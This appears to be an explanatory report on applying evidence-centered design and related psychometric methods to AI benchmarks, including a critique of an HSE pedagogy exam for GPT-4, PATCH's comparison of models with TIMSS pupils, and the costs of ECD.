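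The team works at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow. It was funded by SberDevices, a technology company linked to the Russian bank Sber, which develops the GigaChat language models. The first paper tested only GPT-4, a competitor of GigaChat.

### From a teacher's duties to exam questions

The team based the competency model on Russia's professional standard for teachers, which employers use to hire and manage staff. From the standard, the team picked out duties that a teacher could hand to an assistant, such as marking homework, suggesting teaching materials and keeping records, and condensed these duties into outcomes for two roles. As an assistant working with students, an AI model should design individual learning programmes and prepare assignments. As a consultant to the teacher, it should select lesson materials, turn content into activities, review students'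 work, and analyse data on grades and attendance.

For the task model, experts divided the field into 16 content areas, including classroom management, project-based learning and methods of teaching mathematics. They split each area into smaller units. The team also adapted three levels from Bloom's taxonomy.

| Level | What a question requires | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Recalling facts and concepts | How can an observer tell that a lesson uses "phenomenon-oriented education"? | It starts from a real-life situation and draws on several subjects |
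| Understanding | Interpreting a situation | A teacher praises one boy, Denis, in front of a noisy class. What might happen? | Classmates may turn against Denis, who may start to misbehave |
| Application | Solving a new problem | How should a teacher talk to first-graders from migrant families who speak little Russian? | Constantly, in many situations and in simple words |

The team stopped at application because earlier studies suggested that models would probably fail at higher levels such as analysis, an assumption that is now out of date.

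A blueprint linked the outcomes, content units and levels, and 34 experts wrote questions to fit it. They were university professors, school principals, teachers and other specialists, and 14 had doctorates. All were trained to write questions. They had instructions to base wrong options on mistakes they had seen in their own work, and to avoid hints that would be useless to a person but might help a machine. Most questions have four to seven options, with one or more correct.

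Every question then went through three rounds of review. Supervisors for each content area checked, among other things, that it matched its place in the blueprint and had a correct answer key. Test development specialists checked its general quality, and project managers checked it against the rules for language models. The team also checked for plagiarism, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

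This approach is better than collecting questions first and naming the ability afterwards, because a reader can trace a question to a content unit and a level and see which duties the designers had in mind.

### GPT-4's score and the errors in the paper

The prompt described GPT-4 as a teacher in Russia sitting a bachelor's-level exam and instructed it to reply only with the letters of all the correct options. It answered 1,541 questions correctly, or 39.2 per cent. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

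The score is also lower than it would have been with partial credit. A model that found two of three correct options got zero, the same as one that found none. Guessing also helped less than in an ordinary exam. If a question has five options and one or more may be correct, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.

The paper contains several arithmetic errors. Its results table lists 3,963 questions, which would make the score 38.9 per cent. The reported score of 39.2 per cent fits 3,936, the number given elsewhere, so someone probably swapped two digits.

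The totals for the three levels are a bigger problem. Every question belongs to one level, so the overall score is a weighted average of the three totals and must lie between the lowest and the highest. But all three printed totals are above the overall score of 39.2 per cent. The paper also gives GPT-4's score at each level within each content area, and an appendix gives the number of questions in each of these groups. The last column below shows the level totals calculated from these figures.

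| Level | Questions | Printed score | Correct answers, recalculated | Score, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 713 | 43.9% | 297 | 41.7% |
| Understanding | 1,891 | 48.2% | 757 | 40.0% |
| Application | 1,332 | 41.0% | 487 | 36.6% |
| All questions | 3,936 | 39.2% | 1,541 | 39.2% |

The recalculated answers add up to exactly 1,541, so the detailed figures are consistent and the printed totals are almost certainly wrong.

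The correction removes one of the paper's findings. Kardanova and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored lower on recall than on understanding, and suggested that this was partly because they had left out very simple factual questions. With the corrected totals, GPT-4 scores slightly higher on recall, by a margin small enough to be chance. Application is still the weakest level, about 5 points behind recall.

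Neither version fits Kardanova's claim that AI "excels at retrieving known facts", because GPT-4 got more than half of the recall questions wrong. She makes the claim in HSE University's announcement of the study, *HSE Researchers Develop Novel Approach to Evaluating AI Applications in Education*.

The table of results by content area also omits two of the 16 areas. In the recalculation, these two have the lowest scores, with 27.4 per cent for the design of educational programmes and 27.6 per cent for educational technologies. The highest score was 61.0 per cent, for classroom management.

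### An exam as evidence about assisting a teacher

In the HSE Institute of Education's *Pioneering Psychometrics-Based Assessment of Large Language Models in Education*, Kardanova and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not know enough for teachers to rely on it, calling its performance "insufficient for educational use". Under ECD, this conclusion needs a warrant that connects exam answers to the work of an assistant, and the connection is weak. A model could write useful exercises on fractions without being able to define phenomenon-oriented education, and knowing every definition would not guarantee good exercises.

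Most of the outcomes the team chose leave a work product behind. The team could have asked for those products, as in the following examples.

| Outcome | More direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Design an individual learning programme | A programme for a pupil described in the task, which experienced teachers rate |
| Prepare assignments | A set of exercises, which pupils then try |
| Review students' work | Comments on real essays, compared with teachers' comments |
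| Analyse data about a class | A report on real records, checked against the figures |

The team chose multiple-choice questions because software can score them objectively, but acknowledges that they may miss more complex thinking. *L2-Bench*, by contrast, has models respond to teaching requests in their own words. The HSE paper cites the objection that testing models on professional exams mostly measures subject knowledge and neglects real-world skills. It treats this as a problem with existing benchmarks, but the objection applies equally to a new exam.

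The questions don't cover all the duties either. The team's lists include record-keeping and analyzing attendance data, but no content area is devoted to them. Each area has roughly 250 questions, so methods of teaching mathematics count about as much towards the total as classroom management, but testing an assistant to a history teacher would require a different mix of questions.

Some of the instructions to question writers also conflict with the stated design. The paper says that the content should follow what a good assistant needs to know, and warns against seeking out questions that models cannot answer. But the team told writers to avoid popular sources and left out very simple factual questions. Both choices probably made GPT-4's score lower than it would have been on a fair sample of what teachers ask. They make sense if the test is meant to leave room for improvement, but not if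 it is meant to show how often a teacher would get a wrong answer.

Nobody tried the questions on people. The experts labelled a question "difficult" if they thought that fewer than 30 per cent of undergraduates who had just finished the course would get it right, and "easy" if they thought that more than 70 per cent would. Without data from students, readers cannot tell whether these guesses were good, or whether 39 per cent is a poor result for someone with a teaching degree. The paper uses 50 per cent as a threshold but gives no evidence that a useful assistant needs to reach it. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024), which the team cites, avoided the lack of student data by using mathematics questions that students had already answered.

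Language may also explain the low score. Like the pupil who took a chemistry test in German, GPT-4 may have known some of the material but misread the questions. The cause matters little to a Russian teacher, who needs an assistant that works in Russian, but it matters for the paper's broader conclusion that the model lacked knowledge of pedagogy. The team could have checked whether language was the problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of the questions in English.

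### The promised item analysis

Kardanova and colleagues prefer item response theory to a plain percentage of correct answers, but they tested only one model, and one model's answers are not enough to estimate each question's difficulty. They promised an item analysis in a later article, but it does not seem to have appeared as of late 2026.

Other researchers have shown that such an analysis is feasible. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied item response theory to 71 models' answers to questions aligned with the American medical licensing exam. They also checked that the questions within each of 11 topics measured a single ability. Although they did not use ECD, they carried out a step that was left for later in the ECD benchmark.

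Two members of the HSE team, Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia, published a different kind of follow-up in 2024. *The Evaluation of GenAI Capabilities to Implement Professional Tasks* tested models on more than 13,000 questions on economics, law and education, written by the same method. The scores below are for models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers across the three fields |
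|---|---|
| GigaChat Pro | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 46% |
| GigaChat MAX | 49% |
| OpenAI's o1, which the article calls "GPT-4o1" | 51% |

These scores combine results from three fields, so GPT-4's rise from 39 to 46 per cent doesn't show that it improved at pedagogy. The article thanks SberDevices for the opportunity to run the experiment and says that GPT-4 "did not create a serious competition" for GigaChat Pro, although GPT-4 scored 8 points higher.

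Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia keep the questions secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't run the test. As a result, readers don't know how a model from 2026 would do.

The follow-up does contain some evidence about the design. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia used regression to estimate how much each feature of a question affects the chance of a correct answer. Each step up in expected difficulty lowered that chance by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and each step up in Bloom's taxonomy by 2 points at most. But a factor they call "multiple choice", which evidently means that a question has several correct options, lowered it by 23 to 41 points.

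So the answer format mattered far more than either the expected difficulty or the taxonomy level. Part of this effect is legitimate, since finding three correct options takes more knowledge than finding one, but the scoring rule exaggerates it. A model that picks each correct option 80 per cent of the time and never picks a wrong one will score 80 per cent on questions with one correct option and 51 per cent on questions with three, though its knowledge is the same. An ECD designer could treat each option as a separate observable. If the team kept the models' answers, it could rescore them this way without running the models again.

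Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia draw a different lesson from the weak effect of difficulty. They argue that models make mistakes on easy and hard questions alike, so a professional never knows where to expect an error. That would be a serious defect in an assistant. But questions were labeled "easy" when an expert expected most students to answer them correctly, and no students were tested, so the labels may be poor predictors of difficulty for people too.

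### The shortage of other examples

No other AI evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to state that it was built with ECD. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* names only one adaptation of ECD besides ECBD, and both date from 2024. Some newer benchmarks borrow from the same tradition. For example, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* cites Mislevy and draws a parallel between benchmarking and educational measurement.

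Most of the recent work that combines ECD with AI is about testing people. *Developing a Multi-Agent System to Generate Next Generation Science Assessments* (2026) has AI agents use the framework to write science tests for students. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (2026) uses it to work out how students' access to AI changes what testers can infer about them from their answers.

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* is the closest thing to a second example. It treats the language model as the test taker and the prompt as the task. For a model that marks essays, the claim is that its scores reflect the rubric. This claim would be weaker if the model marked some groups of students less accurately than others.

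This argument fits its task better than the one behind the pedagogy benchmark, because the model does the job that the claim is about. But the study's purpose is to write better prompts, not to build a general test of which models mark essays well. It compares prompts designed with ECD against other ways of prompting a model to score essays.

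## Other principled approaches to test design

ECD is one of several methods in which designers work out what a score should mean before anyone writes a task. In *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025) call five of these methods "principled assessment design". In all five, designers base the construct on research into how people learn the subject, write down their assumptions, and set out from the start the argument for trusting the scores. For example, the Advanced Placement programme began redesigning its science and history exams in 2005, after the US National Research Council criticised them for putting too much weight on facts and procedures.

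Research on how pupils learn is of limited help in testing language models, which don't learn a subject through a sequence of lessons. The other parts of these methods are easier to apply to models. The methods differ mainly in what designers must decide first.

### Embretson's cognitive design system

Susan Embretson's method starts with the mental steps people take to solve one type of item. If designers know which features make those steps harder, they can predict an item's difficulty before anyone tries it, and software can generate new items to a given specification.

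In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson applies the method to matrix puzzles, in which the test taker picks the figure that completes a grid. To solve one of these puzzles, the test taker has to find three rules: a cross changes thickness across the rows, it changes boldness down the columns, and each of three outer shapes appears once in every row and column.

According to an earlier theory by Carpenter, Just and Shell, such puzzles are hard when they have many rules, which strain working memory, or when the rules are abstract. Embretson added three visual features that might make the figures harder to take in: objects that overlap, merge or look distorted. She then designed 30 structures, each with its own combination of features, and filled each with different shapes to make several puzzles. Trials with people gave this equation:

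difficulty = −2.142 + 0.715 × (number of rules) + 0.784 × (abstract) − 0.748 × (merged) − 0.373 × (distorted)

The last three terms are 1 if the puzzle has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model extends the linear logistic test model by adding a second equation, which predicts how sharply each puzzle separates stronger from weaker solvers. Together, the two equations give the following predictions for a person with an ability of zero.

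| Puzzle | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | −1.4 | 87% |
| Three rules | 0.0 | 50% |
| Three rules, abstract | 0.8 | 27% |
| Three rules, merged objects | −0.7 | 66% |

The last row is odd because Embretson included merged objects as a possible source of difficulty, but in the equation they make a puzzle easier. An equation can therefore predict difficulty fairly well even if the theory behind it is wrong about a particular feature.

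Embretson also used 90 puzzles to compare the equations with less constrained statistical models. A model that estimated every puzzle separately naturally fitted the answers best. A model that gave each of the 30 structures its own values achieved 88 per cent of that model's improvement over one that treated all puzzles alike, while the five features achieved only 48 per cent. So puzzles with the same structure were nearly interchangeable, but the theory left much of the difference between structures unexplained.

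This work yields a large supply of items. According to Embretson, conventional test makers typically lose 30 to 50 per cent of their items in trials. With a good difficulty equation, they can use new items without trials and make up for the small loss of accuracy by adding a few more to the test. The method doesn't show whether the scores are useful for anything, so designers must establish that by comparing them with other measures.

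### Wilson's BEAR Assessment System

Mark Wilson of the University of California, Berkeley, starts designing a test with an ordered set of levels. *Construct Modeling* introduces the four "building blocks" of the Berkeley Evaluation and Assessment Research (BEAR) Assessment System: a construct map, an items design, an outcome space and a measurement model. The construct map describes one ability from its lowest level to its highest. *The BEAR Assessment System* calls this map a progress variable and stresses that its levels should differ in kind, so that teachers can also use them to plan lessons.

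According to its *Assessment Development Framework*, Stanford's ROAR project builds its reading comprehension tests by mapping each construct, such as vocabulary, syntax or inference, and using the map to design the questions, the wrong options and the scoring rules.

In an invented example of an inference question, pupils read that Tom came home, shook out his umbrella and frowned at the paw prints on the carpet. They are then asked why he frowned.

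| Level | What the reader does | Option at this level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats a nearby detail | Because of the umbrella | 0 |
| 2 | Finds the cause given in the text | Because there were paw prints on the carpet | 1 |
| 3 | Adds what the text implies | Because an animal had come in from the rain and dirtied the carpet | 2 |

The first two columns are the construct map. The question and its options belong to the items design, and the outcome space is the rule that turns each option into a score. The measurement model places pupils and levels on a single scale, which designers draw as a chart called a Wright map. If the step from level 1 to level 2 is at −0.8 and the step from level 2 to level 3 is at 0.9, a pupil at 0.5 is more likely to choose the level 2 option than either of the others.

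Designers can also use the chart to check the map. If pupils find level 3 easier to reach than level 2, the designers have misjudged the order or written bad questions. The same happened when language models answered Chen and colleagues' questions based on Bloom's taxonomy. A BEAR designer would have had to revise the levels or the questions before reporting results by level.

A construct map doesn't explain why a reader is stuck at level 2. The cause could be a poor memory, a small vocabulary or a habit of reading too fast.

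### Assessment engineering and principled design for efficacy

Assessment engineering, which Luecht (2008) described in a conference talk, also begins with construct maps, but its designers then organise test production rather like a factory. They choose the points on the scale where the test needs tasks, specify what a task at each point demands, and write several templates for each specification. They then use statistics to check that the templates produce tasks of the intended difficulty.

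Suppose an accountancy exam needs many questions with difficulty near the pass mark. One template gives a machine's price, lifetime and resale value and asks for its yearly depreciation, while another gives the depreciation and asks for the resale value. Writers put in new numbers for each sitting, and if some versions turn out much harder than others, they tighten the template. Luecht reported that applications of this approach were under development for several large American exams, including the one for certified public accountants.

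If assessment engineering works well enough, examiners might not need people's answers to estimate each question's difficulty. Thomas (2016), in *A Comparison of Traditional Test Blueprinting to Assessment Engineering*, used four real assessments to compare difficulties calculated from task models with difficulties estimated from answers. Anyone who wants to skip trying out questions on people would need to make such a comparison first.

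Principled design for efficacy, by Paul Nichols, Steve Ferrara and Emily Lai, is named for its aim that a test should have its intended effect on learners. Huff and colleagues count it among the five methods. An AI evaluation has no learner to benefit, so this aim applies only loosely, for example when a developer uses the results to decide what to train next.

### The methods compared with ECD

| | ECD | Cognitive design system | BEAR | Assessment engineering |
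|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed first | The claim about the test taker | The steps in solving one type of item | The levels of an ability | The points on a scale that need tasks |
| Left open | The theory of the ability | The use of the scores | The processes behind each level | The decision that the scale should inform |
| Need for a cognitive theory | Helpful | Essential, and it must predict difficulty | Must explain the order of the levels | Must say what tasks at each point demand |
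| Number of attributes | One or many, in any combination | Usually one score per item type | One per map | One per map |
| Control of difficulty | Optional, through task features | Strong, before any trial | Checked in trials | Strong, through templates |
| Open-ended work | Good fit | Poor fit, because software must be able to list the features that matter | Good fit, if raters can sort answers into levels | Moderate fit, if a template can produce comparable tasks |
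| Expertise | Subject experts, task designers, statisticians | Cognitive psychologists, statisticians, programmers | Subject experts, statisticians | Subject experts, template designers, statisticians |

Designers can combine these methods. A construct map can define one attribute in an ECD competency model, and Embretson's equation can go into a task model. ECD doesn't supply either, so a designer with no theory of difficulty has to find one elsewhere or do without.

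### Kane's validation of existing tests

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a way to judge interpretations of test scores, regardless of who built the test or when. The evaluator writes out the inferences that lead from the answers to a proposed use of the scores, then looks for evidence on each, especially the doubtful ones.

Suppose a buyer wants to use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to choose a model for work that requires logical reasoning. Most of the evidence in the table comes from Bean and colleagues' study of the benchmark.

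| Inference | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A matching final number shows that the model solved the problem | Reasonable, although an arithmetic slip can hide good reasoning |
| The model would do as well on new problems of the same kind | Doubtful for models that do markedly worse on new problems |
| Success on these problems shows logical reasoning | Needs a further argument |
| The model with the best score is the one to buy | Depends on the buyer's own work and costs |

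The buyer cannot change GSM8K, so they can only address a weak inference by collecting more evidence or claiming less. An ECD designer who finds the same weakness while the test is still on paper can change the tasks. Kane's approach and ECD differ mostly in timing, but they overlap. Kane also encouraged test developers to draft the argument while they build the test, and outsiders can use the ECBD worksheet to examine a finished benchmark.

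### PATCH and the eighth-grade mathematics test

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, apply psychometrics to language models without using ECD. They begin with the eight steps psychometricians follow to develop a test for people.

1. Specify the construct and the need for the test.
2. Plan the number and format of the items and the statistical properties they should have.
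3. Develop the items: refine the construct, have experts write and review questions, try them out on a representative sample and analyse the answers.
4. Assemble the test and its scoring instructions.
5. Give it to the intended test takers.
6. Analyse the items again and leave faulty ones out of the scoring.
7. Score the answers and convert the scores to a common scale.
8. Write a technical manual.

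Benchmark builders usually do something similar but often skip the statistical analysis of items. Fang and colleagues also point out that GSM8K doesn't specify a school grade and covers algebra but not geometry or data.

PATCH itself lets evaluators avoid most of this work by borrowing a test that other people have already validated. They give the test to a model, and use item response theory to put the model and the human test takers on the same scale. For multiple-choice questions, the formula allows for guessing:

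P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(1.7a(θ − b))

Apart from the scaling constant 1.7, the only new term is c, the chance that someone with very little ability picks the right option.

A borrowed test needs a clearly defined human population, public questions, and either people's answers or published item statistics. Fang and colleagues knew of only two academic tests that met these conditions without a special arrangement. These were certain years of TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, and of PIRLS, its counterpart for reading.

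The final version of *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* reports a study using 88 eighth-grade mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011. Pupils in 56 countries and regions had taken that year's test, typically about 4,000 in each. Four models answered the questions with 11 slightly different prompts, and the researchers marked the answers by hand using the official guide.

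Fang and colleagues scored the test in two ways, and GPT-4 with Vision came first both times. By plain accuracy, it was significantly ahead of South Korea, the best human group (p < 0.01), which suggested superhuman performance. With item response theory, its lead was no longer significant (p = 0.24), and they ranked it level with South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei. Most other ranks barely changed, although Hungary fell five places.

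Fang and colleagues use item response theory to reject the claim of superhuman performance. But a non-significant difference is not evidence that two groups are equal, so the result is better read as inconclusive. "Superhuman" also means little here, since the comparison is with each country's average 13- or 14-year-old.

PATCH also takes its question difficulties from human test-takers. If a model finds different questions hard than people do, as chatbots did on the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues analysed, its ability estimate may be misleading. Fang and colleagues accept that using tests validated only on people is debatable, and call for tests validated on models too. They think contamination is unlikely, partly because the models could not recall questions from their TIMSS identification numbers. This is weak evidence, because a model could remember a question without remembering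 its number.

School tests also become too easy to measure stronger models. The study estimated ability by maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. If a model answers all 88 questions correctly, that estimate is infinite, so the method can't place the model on the scale. Evaluators who want to compare stronger models with people need harder tests, but few of those have been given to a representative sample of people.

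### The choice of method for an AI evaluation

A construct map suits a single ability with recognisable levels. For example, a map of how well a model handles conflicting sources might have ignoring the conflict at the lowest level, mentioning it at the next, and explaining which source to trust and why at the highest. The OECD's capability scales also have ordered levels, but a BEAR designer would need tasks for every level and evidence that systems that succeed at level 4 also succeed at level 3.

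ECD is the better choice for testing agents that draw on several abilities at once. An evaluator could make one map for diagnosing faults and another for using tools, but the maps alone don't show which level to lower when an agent fails a task that needs both. In ECD, designers must decide this when they build the evidence model. A BEAR designer could add a statistical model with several attributes, but would then have to specify the same links between tasks and attributes.

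Embretson's method suits evaluators who need a constant supply of unseen puzzles and can list the features that affect difficulty. They should estimate each feature's weight from models' answers, not people's. More rules make a matrix puzzle harder for people partly because working memory is limited, and a model that can write out each rule as it goes may not have the same trouble.

Assessment engineering fits a developer that tests every new release and wants fresh tasks of the same difficulty each time. The developer would have to keep adding harder templates as its models improved. PATCH is useful for claims that compare a model with a known group of people, provided the test is hard enough for the model.

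Many people who use AI evaluations have no say in their design. A hospital or school that must choose a model next month from published scores can't apply these design methods, but it can write out Kane's chain of inferences and test the doubtful ones on a sample of its own work.

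## Costs and criticisms

ECD has been available for more than twenty years, but few test makers have adopted the whole method. Huff and colleagues, who recommend ECD and related methods, knew of no large operational testing programme that applied all their essential elements. They suggest that funders and users value these methods less than conventional test development. Firm figures for the cost of ECD are rare, so the case against it rests mostly on the difficulties people had using it.

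### The redesign of the Advanced Placement exams

The College Board's Advanced Placement (AP) programme offers college-level courses and exams to American high school students. Most colleges give credit for a good score. In 2008, more than 1.5 million students took over 2.7 million AP exams, according to *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design and the Advanced Placement Program* (Brennan, 2010). Brennan, a psychometrician, was commenting on four articles, published together in *Applied Measurement in Education*, about the College Board's use of ECD to redesign the exams.

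The College Board wanted to redesign its courses and exams to reflect research on how students learn, and to make scores mean the same thing from one version of an exam to the next. By 2009, four years into the work, the redesign covered four science exams, three history exams and six world language exams, but students would not take the first new versions for some time.

For each subject, experts produced a ranked list of content and skills, a set of claims about students, the evidence each claim required, and descriptions of typical work at each score level. The designers then used these to write templates for exam questions. In the sciences, they organised each course into a few "big ideas" and divided these into "enduring understandings", which became the main targets of teaching and testing.

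The subject experts had a lot to learn, and they struggled to decide how detailed a claim should be. "Understands evolution", for example, is too broad to guide a question writer, but separate claims for every fact about finches would fill hundreds of pages. The project's members argued that closer links between curriculum, teaching and exams largely made up for these difficulties.

A small part of the cost is on public record. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists an award of $198,442 to the University of Illinois at Chicago to study how faithfully the designers of the new science exams could carry out ECD. The researchers planned to review draft questions in biology and chemistry, analyse pilot results, interview staff and observe students working through questions. The redesign itself must have cost far more than this study of it.

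### Partial adoption under the full name

In its redesign, the College Board kept the usual three-hour limit, the scale from 1 to 5, and the rule that written answers count for 40 to 60 per cent of the score. Usually only one person marked each written answer. Brennan therefore regards the redesign as only a partial use of ECD and thinks these constraints probably affected the evidence model most.

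Suppose one biology student is excellent at designing experiments but weak on theory, and another is the reverse. Both may receive a 4 on the five-point scale, and a college that sees only that score cannot tell them apart, however carefully the designers separated the claims about experimental design and theory.

Huff and colleagues defend partial adoption, arguing that a team gains something from even one element of these methods as long as its members keep questioning their own assumptions. That is plausible, but partial adoption makes the ECD label much less informative. The label can apply both to a team that wrote down its claims and then scored the test as usual and to one that rebuilt its scoring around the claims. The Russian pedagogy benchmark, for example, had a detailed blueprint but no item analysis. Readers would learn more if teams listed which parts of the method they had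 carried out.

### Vocabulary, paperwork and staff

ECD's terms are not all new, but Brennan points out that anyone who wants to apply the method must learn a new language for talking about tests. Even Huff, Steinberg and Matts, who wrote the overview of the AP redesign, found that the terms tended to hinder communication.

Mislevy and Haertel count a common language among the benefits of ECD. It probably helps a team that works together for years, but a teacher who joins for a two-day workshop may spend much of it learning what an evidence model is. Huff and colleagues reply that teams can use whatever terms they like, as long as they do the reasoning.

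Evidence-centered design can also require a lot of paperwork. Huff and colleagues propose 32 criteria for checking how a team developed its descriptions of performance levels, its design patterns and its questions. The evidence they suggest includes panel members' qualifications, records of their disagreements, and surveys of how confident they felt.

Supporters answer that designers need most of these documents anyway to write the test. The documents could also replace other work. American states often commission a study of whether finished questions match the curriculum, and Huff and colleagues argue that ECD makes most such studies unnecessary because designers record the match as they go. But they concede that many states may still insist on an independent study, in which case the test maker pays for both the documents and the study.

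It is harder to save on staffing. In *Using the Principled Assessment Design in Inquiry (PADI) System*, Vendlinski, Haertel and colleagues (2013) explain that good questions about scientific inquiry require science specialists, assessment designers and classroom teachers. Complex tests also need statisticians and programmers. Brennan expects the evidence model to cause the most trouble, because many innovative tests have failed for lack of defensible scoring rules, which take extensive pilot studies to develop.

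Conventional test development uses many of the same specialists, but they often work in sequence, with writers handing finished questions to statisticians. ECD requires them to work together from the start. This takes more meetings, but it may prevent wasted work, such as writing fifty essay questions before anyone notices that the scores cannot distinguish passing from failing performance.

### The missing comparison with conventional tests

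These costs are harder to accept because it is unclear whether ECD produces better tests. Brennan observes that ECD requires designers to support every claim with evidence, and proposes holding the method to the same standard. Its supporters claim, among other things, that it makes scores easier to interpret and different versions of a test more comparable, and that it is cost-effective. The four AP articles offered little data on these claims, partly because the new exams were unfinished.

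Brennan suggests a "bake-off" in which developers use ECD and at least one conventional method to build the same test, making two or more versions with each method. The psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed a similar experiment in 1971. If equally able groups of students averaged 61 and 62 on the two ECD versions, but 58 and 64 on the two conventional ones, that would be evidence that ECD makes versions more comparable. To compare validity, researchers could check which scores better predicted the students' grades in later college courses.

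Brennan knew of no such experiment for any testing programme and thought one would be too costly for a programme as complex as AP. Later experiments are hard to find. In 2025, Huff and colleagues were still calling for a large-scale example to show that these methods give the best return on investment.

The lack of a comparison does not show that ECD fails. Brennan expected ECD to make the AP exams more comparable and thought the redesign would probably improve the conclusions people drew from scores. The objection is to the stronger claim that ECD builds validity into a test in advance. An AP chemistry exam could follow its blueprint exactly and still be a poor guide to who is ready for second-year chemistry, as supporters such as Zieky accept.

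### Whether reuse repays the cost

The main reply to complaints about cost is that designers can reuse design patterns and task models. Vendlinski and colleagues state that reusing components speeds up development and keeps a testing programme consistent. Work on their own software for doing so began in 2001 or 2002, but it was not fully operational until 2007.

In *Use of Evidence-Centered Design to Develop Learning Maps-Based Assessments*, Bechard, Clark and colleagues (2019) warn that evidence-based methods can be "time consuming, resource intensive, and complex to implement", and describe a reusable task template they developed to reduce these problems in a large American testing programme.

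Claims that ECD produces savings are easier to find than measurements of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a conventional task takes 10 hours to write, while an ECD team spends 300 hours on design patterns, task models and scoring rules, and then 6 hours on each task. The ECD team would break even at 75 tasks.

| Tasks needed | Conventional method | ECD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 hours | 540 hours |
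| 75 | 750 hours | 750 hours |
| 200 | 2,000 hours | 1,500 hours |

ECD recovers its initial 300 hours after 300 / (10 − 6) = 75 tasks. If the templates saved only one hour per task, this would take 300 tasks. The reply is therefore strongest for programmes that need many similar tasks every year. But those programmes may already have good templates of their own, in which case ECD would save them less.

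### Extra difficulties for AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks often contain hundreds of tasks, so their builders could break even with the first release. Delay may matter more to them than hours of work. Models mastered ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its launch, and a team that spends as long studying its field and writing claims may release a test that the newest models already pass.

Some of the work would still be usable. If a claim is about finding faults in programs, the team can keep the claim and the scoring rules and switch to longer programs. This works only if longer programs are still harder for models, which the team can't assume after Peh and colleagues' results.

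Benchmark builders also tend to come from machine learning rather than educational measurement. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included the uncertainty estimates that are routine in professional testing. Huff and colleagues similarly complain that most of the models behind the many AI products now entering the educational testing market were developed without any input from test design theory. A small laboratory that wanted to use ECD properly would probably have to hire someone who knew it.

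Without that expertise, documentation can become a formality. A team could finish its benchmark, fill in the ECBD worksheet afterwards, and justify its metric by calling it "standard", as the papers in the ECBD audits often did. A reviewer could guard against this by asking what the team changed because of the worksheet. If nothing changed, the worksheet probably described decisions the team had already made for other reasons.

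### Language models as question writers

Language models might reduce the cost of ECD if much of that cost is expert labour. In February 2026, *Developing a Multi-Agent System to Generate Next Generation Science Assessments* reported a trial with five agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One agent identified the knowledge and skills to test, and another listed the behaviour that would be evidence of them. A third devised an everyday scenario, and a fourth wrote the task and its scoring guide. The fifth checked the result and could return it up to three times. A separate image model then drew a picture for the task.

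The researchers compared 30 of these tasks with 30 that human experts had written for the same American science standards. Two science education specialists rated all 60. The table shows how many tasks fully met some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Human tasks (of 30) | Machine tasks (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the intended science standard | 30 | 30 |
| Suits students from different backgrounds | 27 | 30 |
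| Likely to interest students | 16 | 6 |
| Produces evidence that a scorer can use | 25 | 16 |
| Clear | 29 | 2 |
| Has a coherent picture | 30 | 2 |

The low clarity score came mostly from garbled words in the pictures; the written instructions were generally clear. The checking agent could not have caught these errors, because the system drew each picture only after the check. Newer image models would probably make fewer such errors.

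The result for usable evidence is more worrying, because the purpose of ECD is to secure such evidence. Some machine-written tasks included the instruction "answer the following questions" but no questions. Others required students to analyse a model when the standard required them to develop one. The researchers describe the two sets as comparable in quality overall, but they were comparable mainly in their match to the standards and in the level of thinking they required.

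The human experts had also used ECD, so the trial compares two ways of applying the method and does not show whether the method itself helped. The researchers did not measure time or cost either. An expert who has to repair nearly half the tasks might save little by starting from machine drafts.

### Language models as essay scorers

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, a study from October 2026, comes closer to Brennan's bake-off, although it compares prompts rather than tests. The researchers had one model, GPT-OSS-120B, score 500 stories by American pupils in each of grades 6, 7 and 8. Each grade had a single writing task, and trained people had already scored the stories from 0 to 4.

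The researchers tried three common kinds of prompt, each in a conventional version and an ECD version. The ECD version set out the skill the score should reflect, the task the pupils received, the rules of evidence, and the argument linking evidence to score. In that version, the researchers also told the model to consider other explanations for the evidence, such as copying from the source text.

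In the table, exact agreement is the share of stories to which the model and people gave the same score, averaged over the three grades. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and test makers generally consider 0.7 acceptable for automated scoring.

| Kind of prompt | Exact agreement, conventional | Exact agreement, ECD | Weighted kappa, conventional | Weighted kappa, ECD |
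|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 46% | 53% | 0.63–0.64 | 0.68–0.73 |
| With scored examples | 48% | 70% | 0.69–0.71 | 0.81–0.89 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 41% | 51% | 0.50–0.55 | 0.62–0.67 |

The ECD version did better for every kind of prompt in every grade. The best one still fell well short of the two human raters, who agreed exactly on about 91 per cent of stories.

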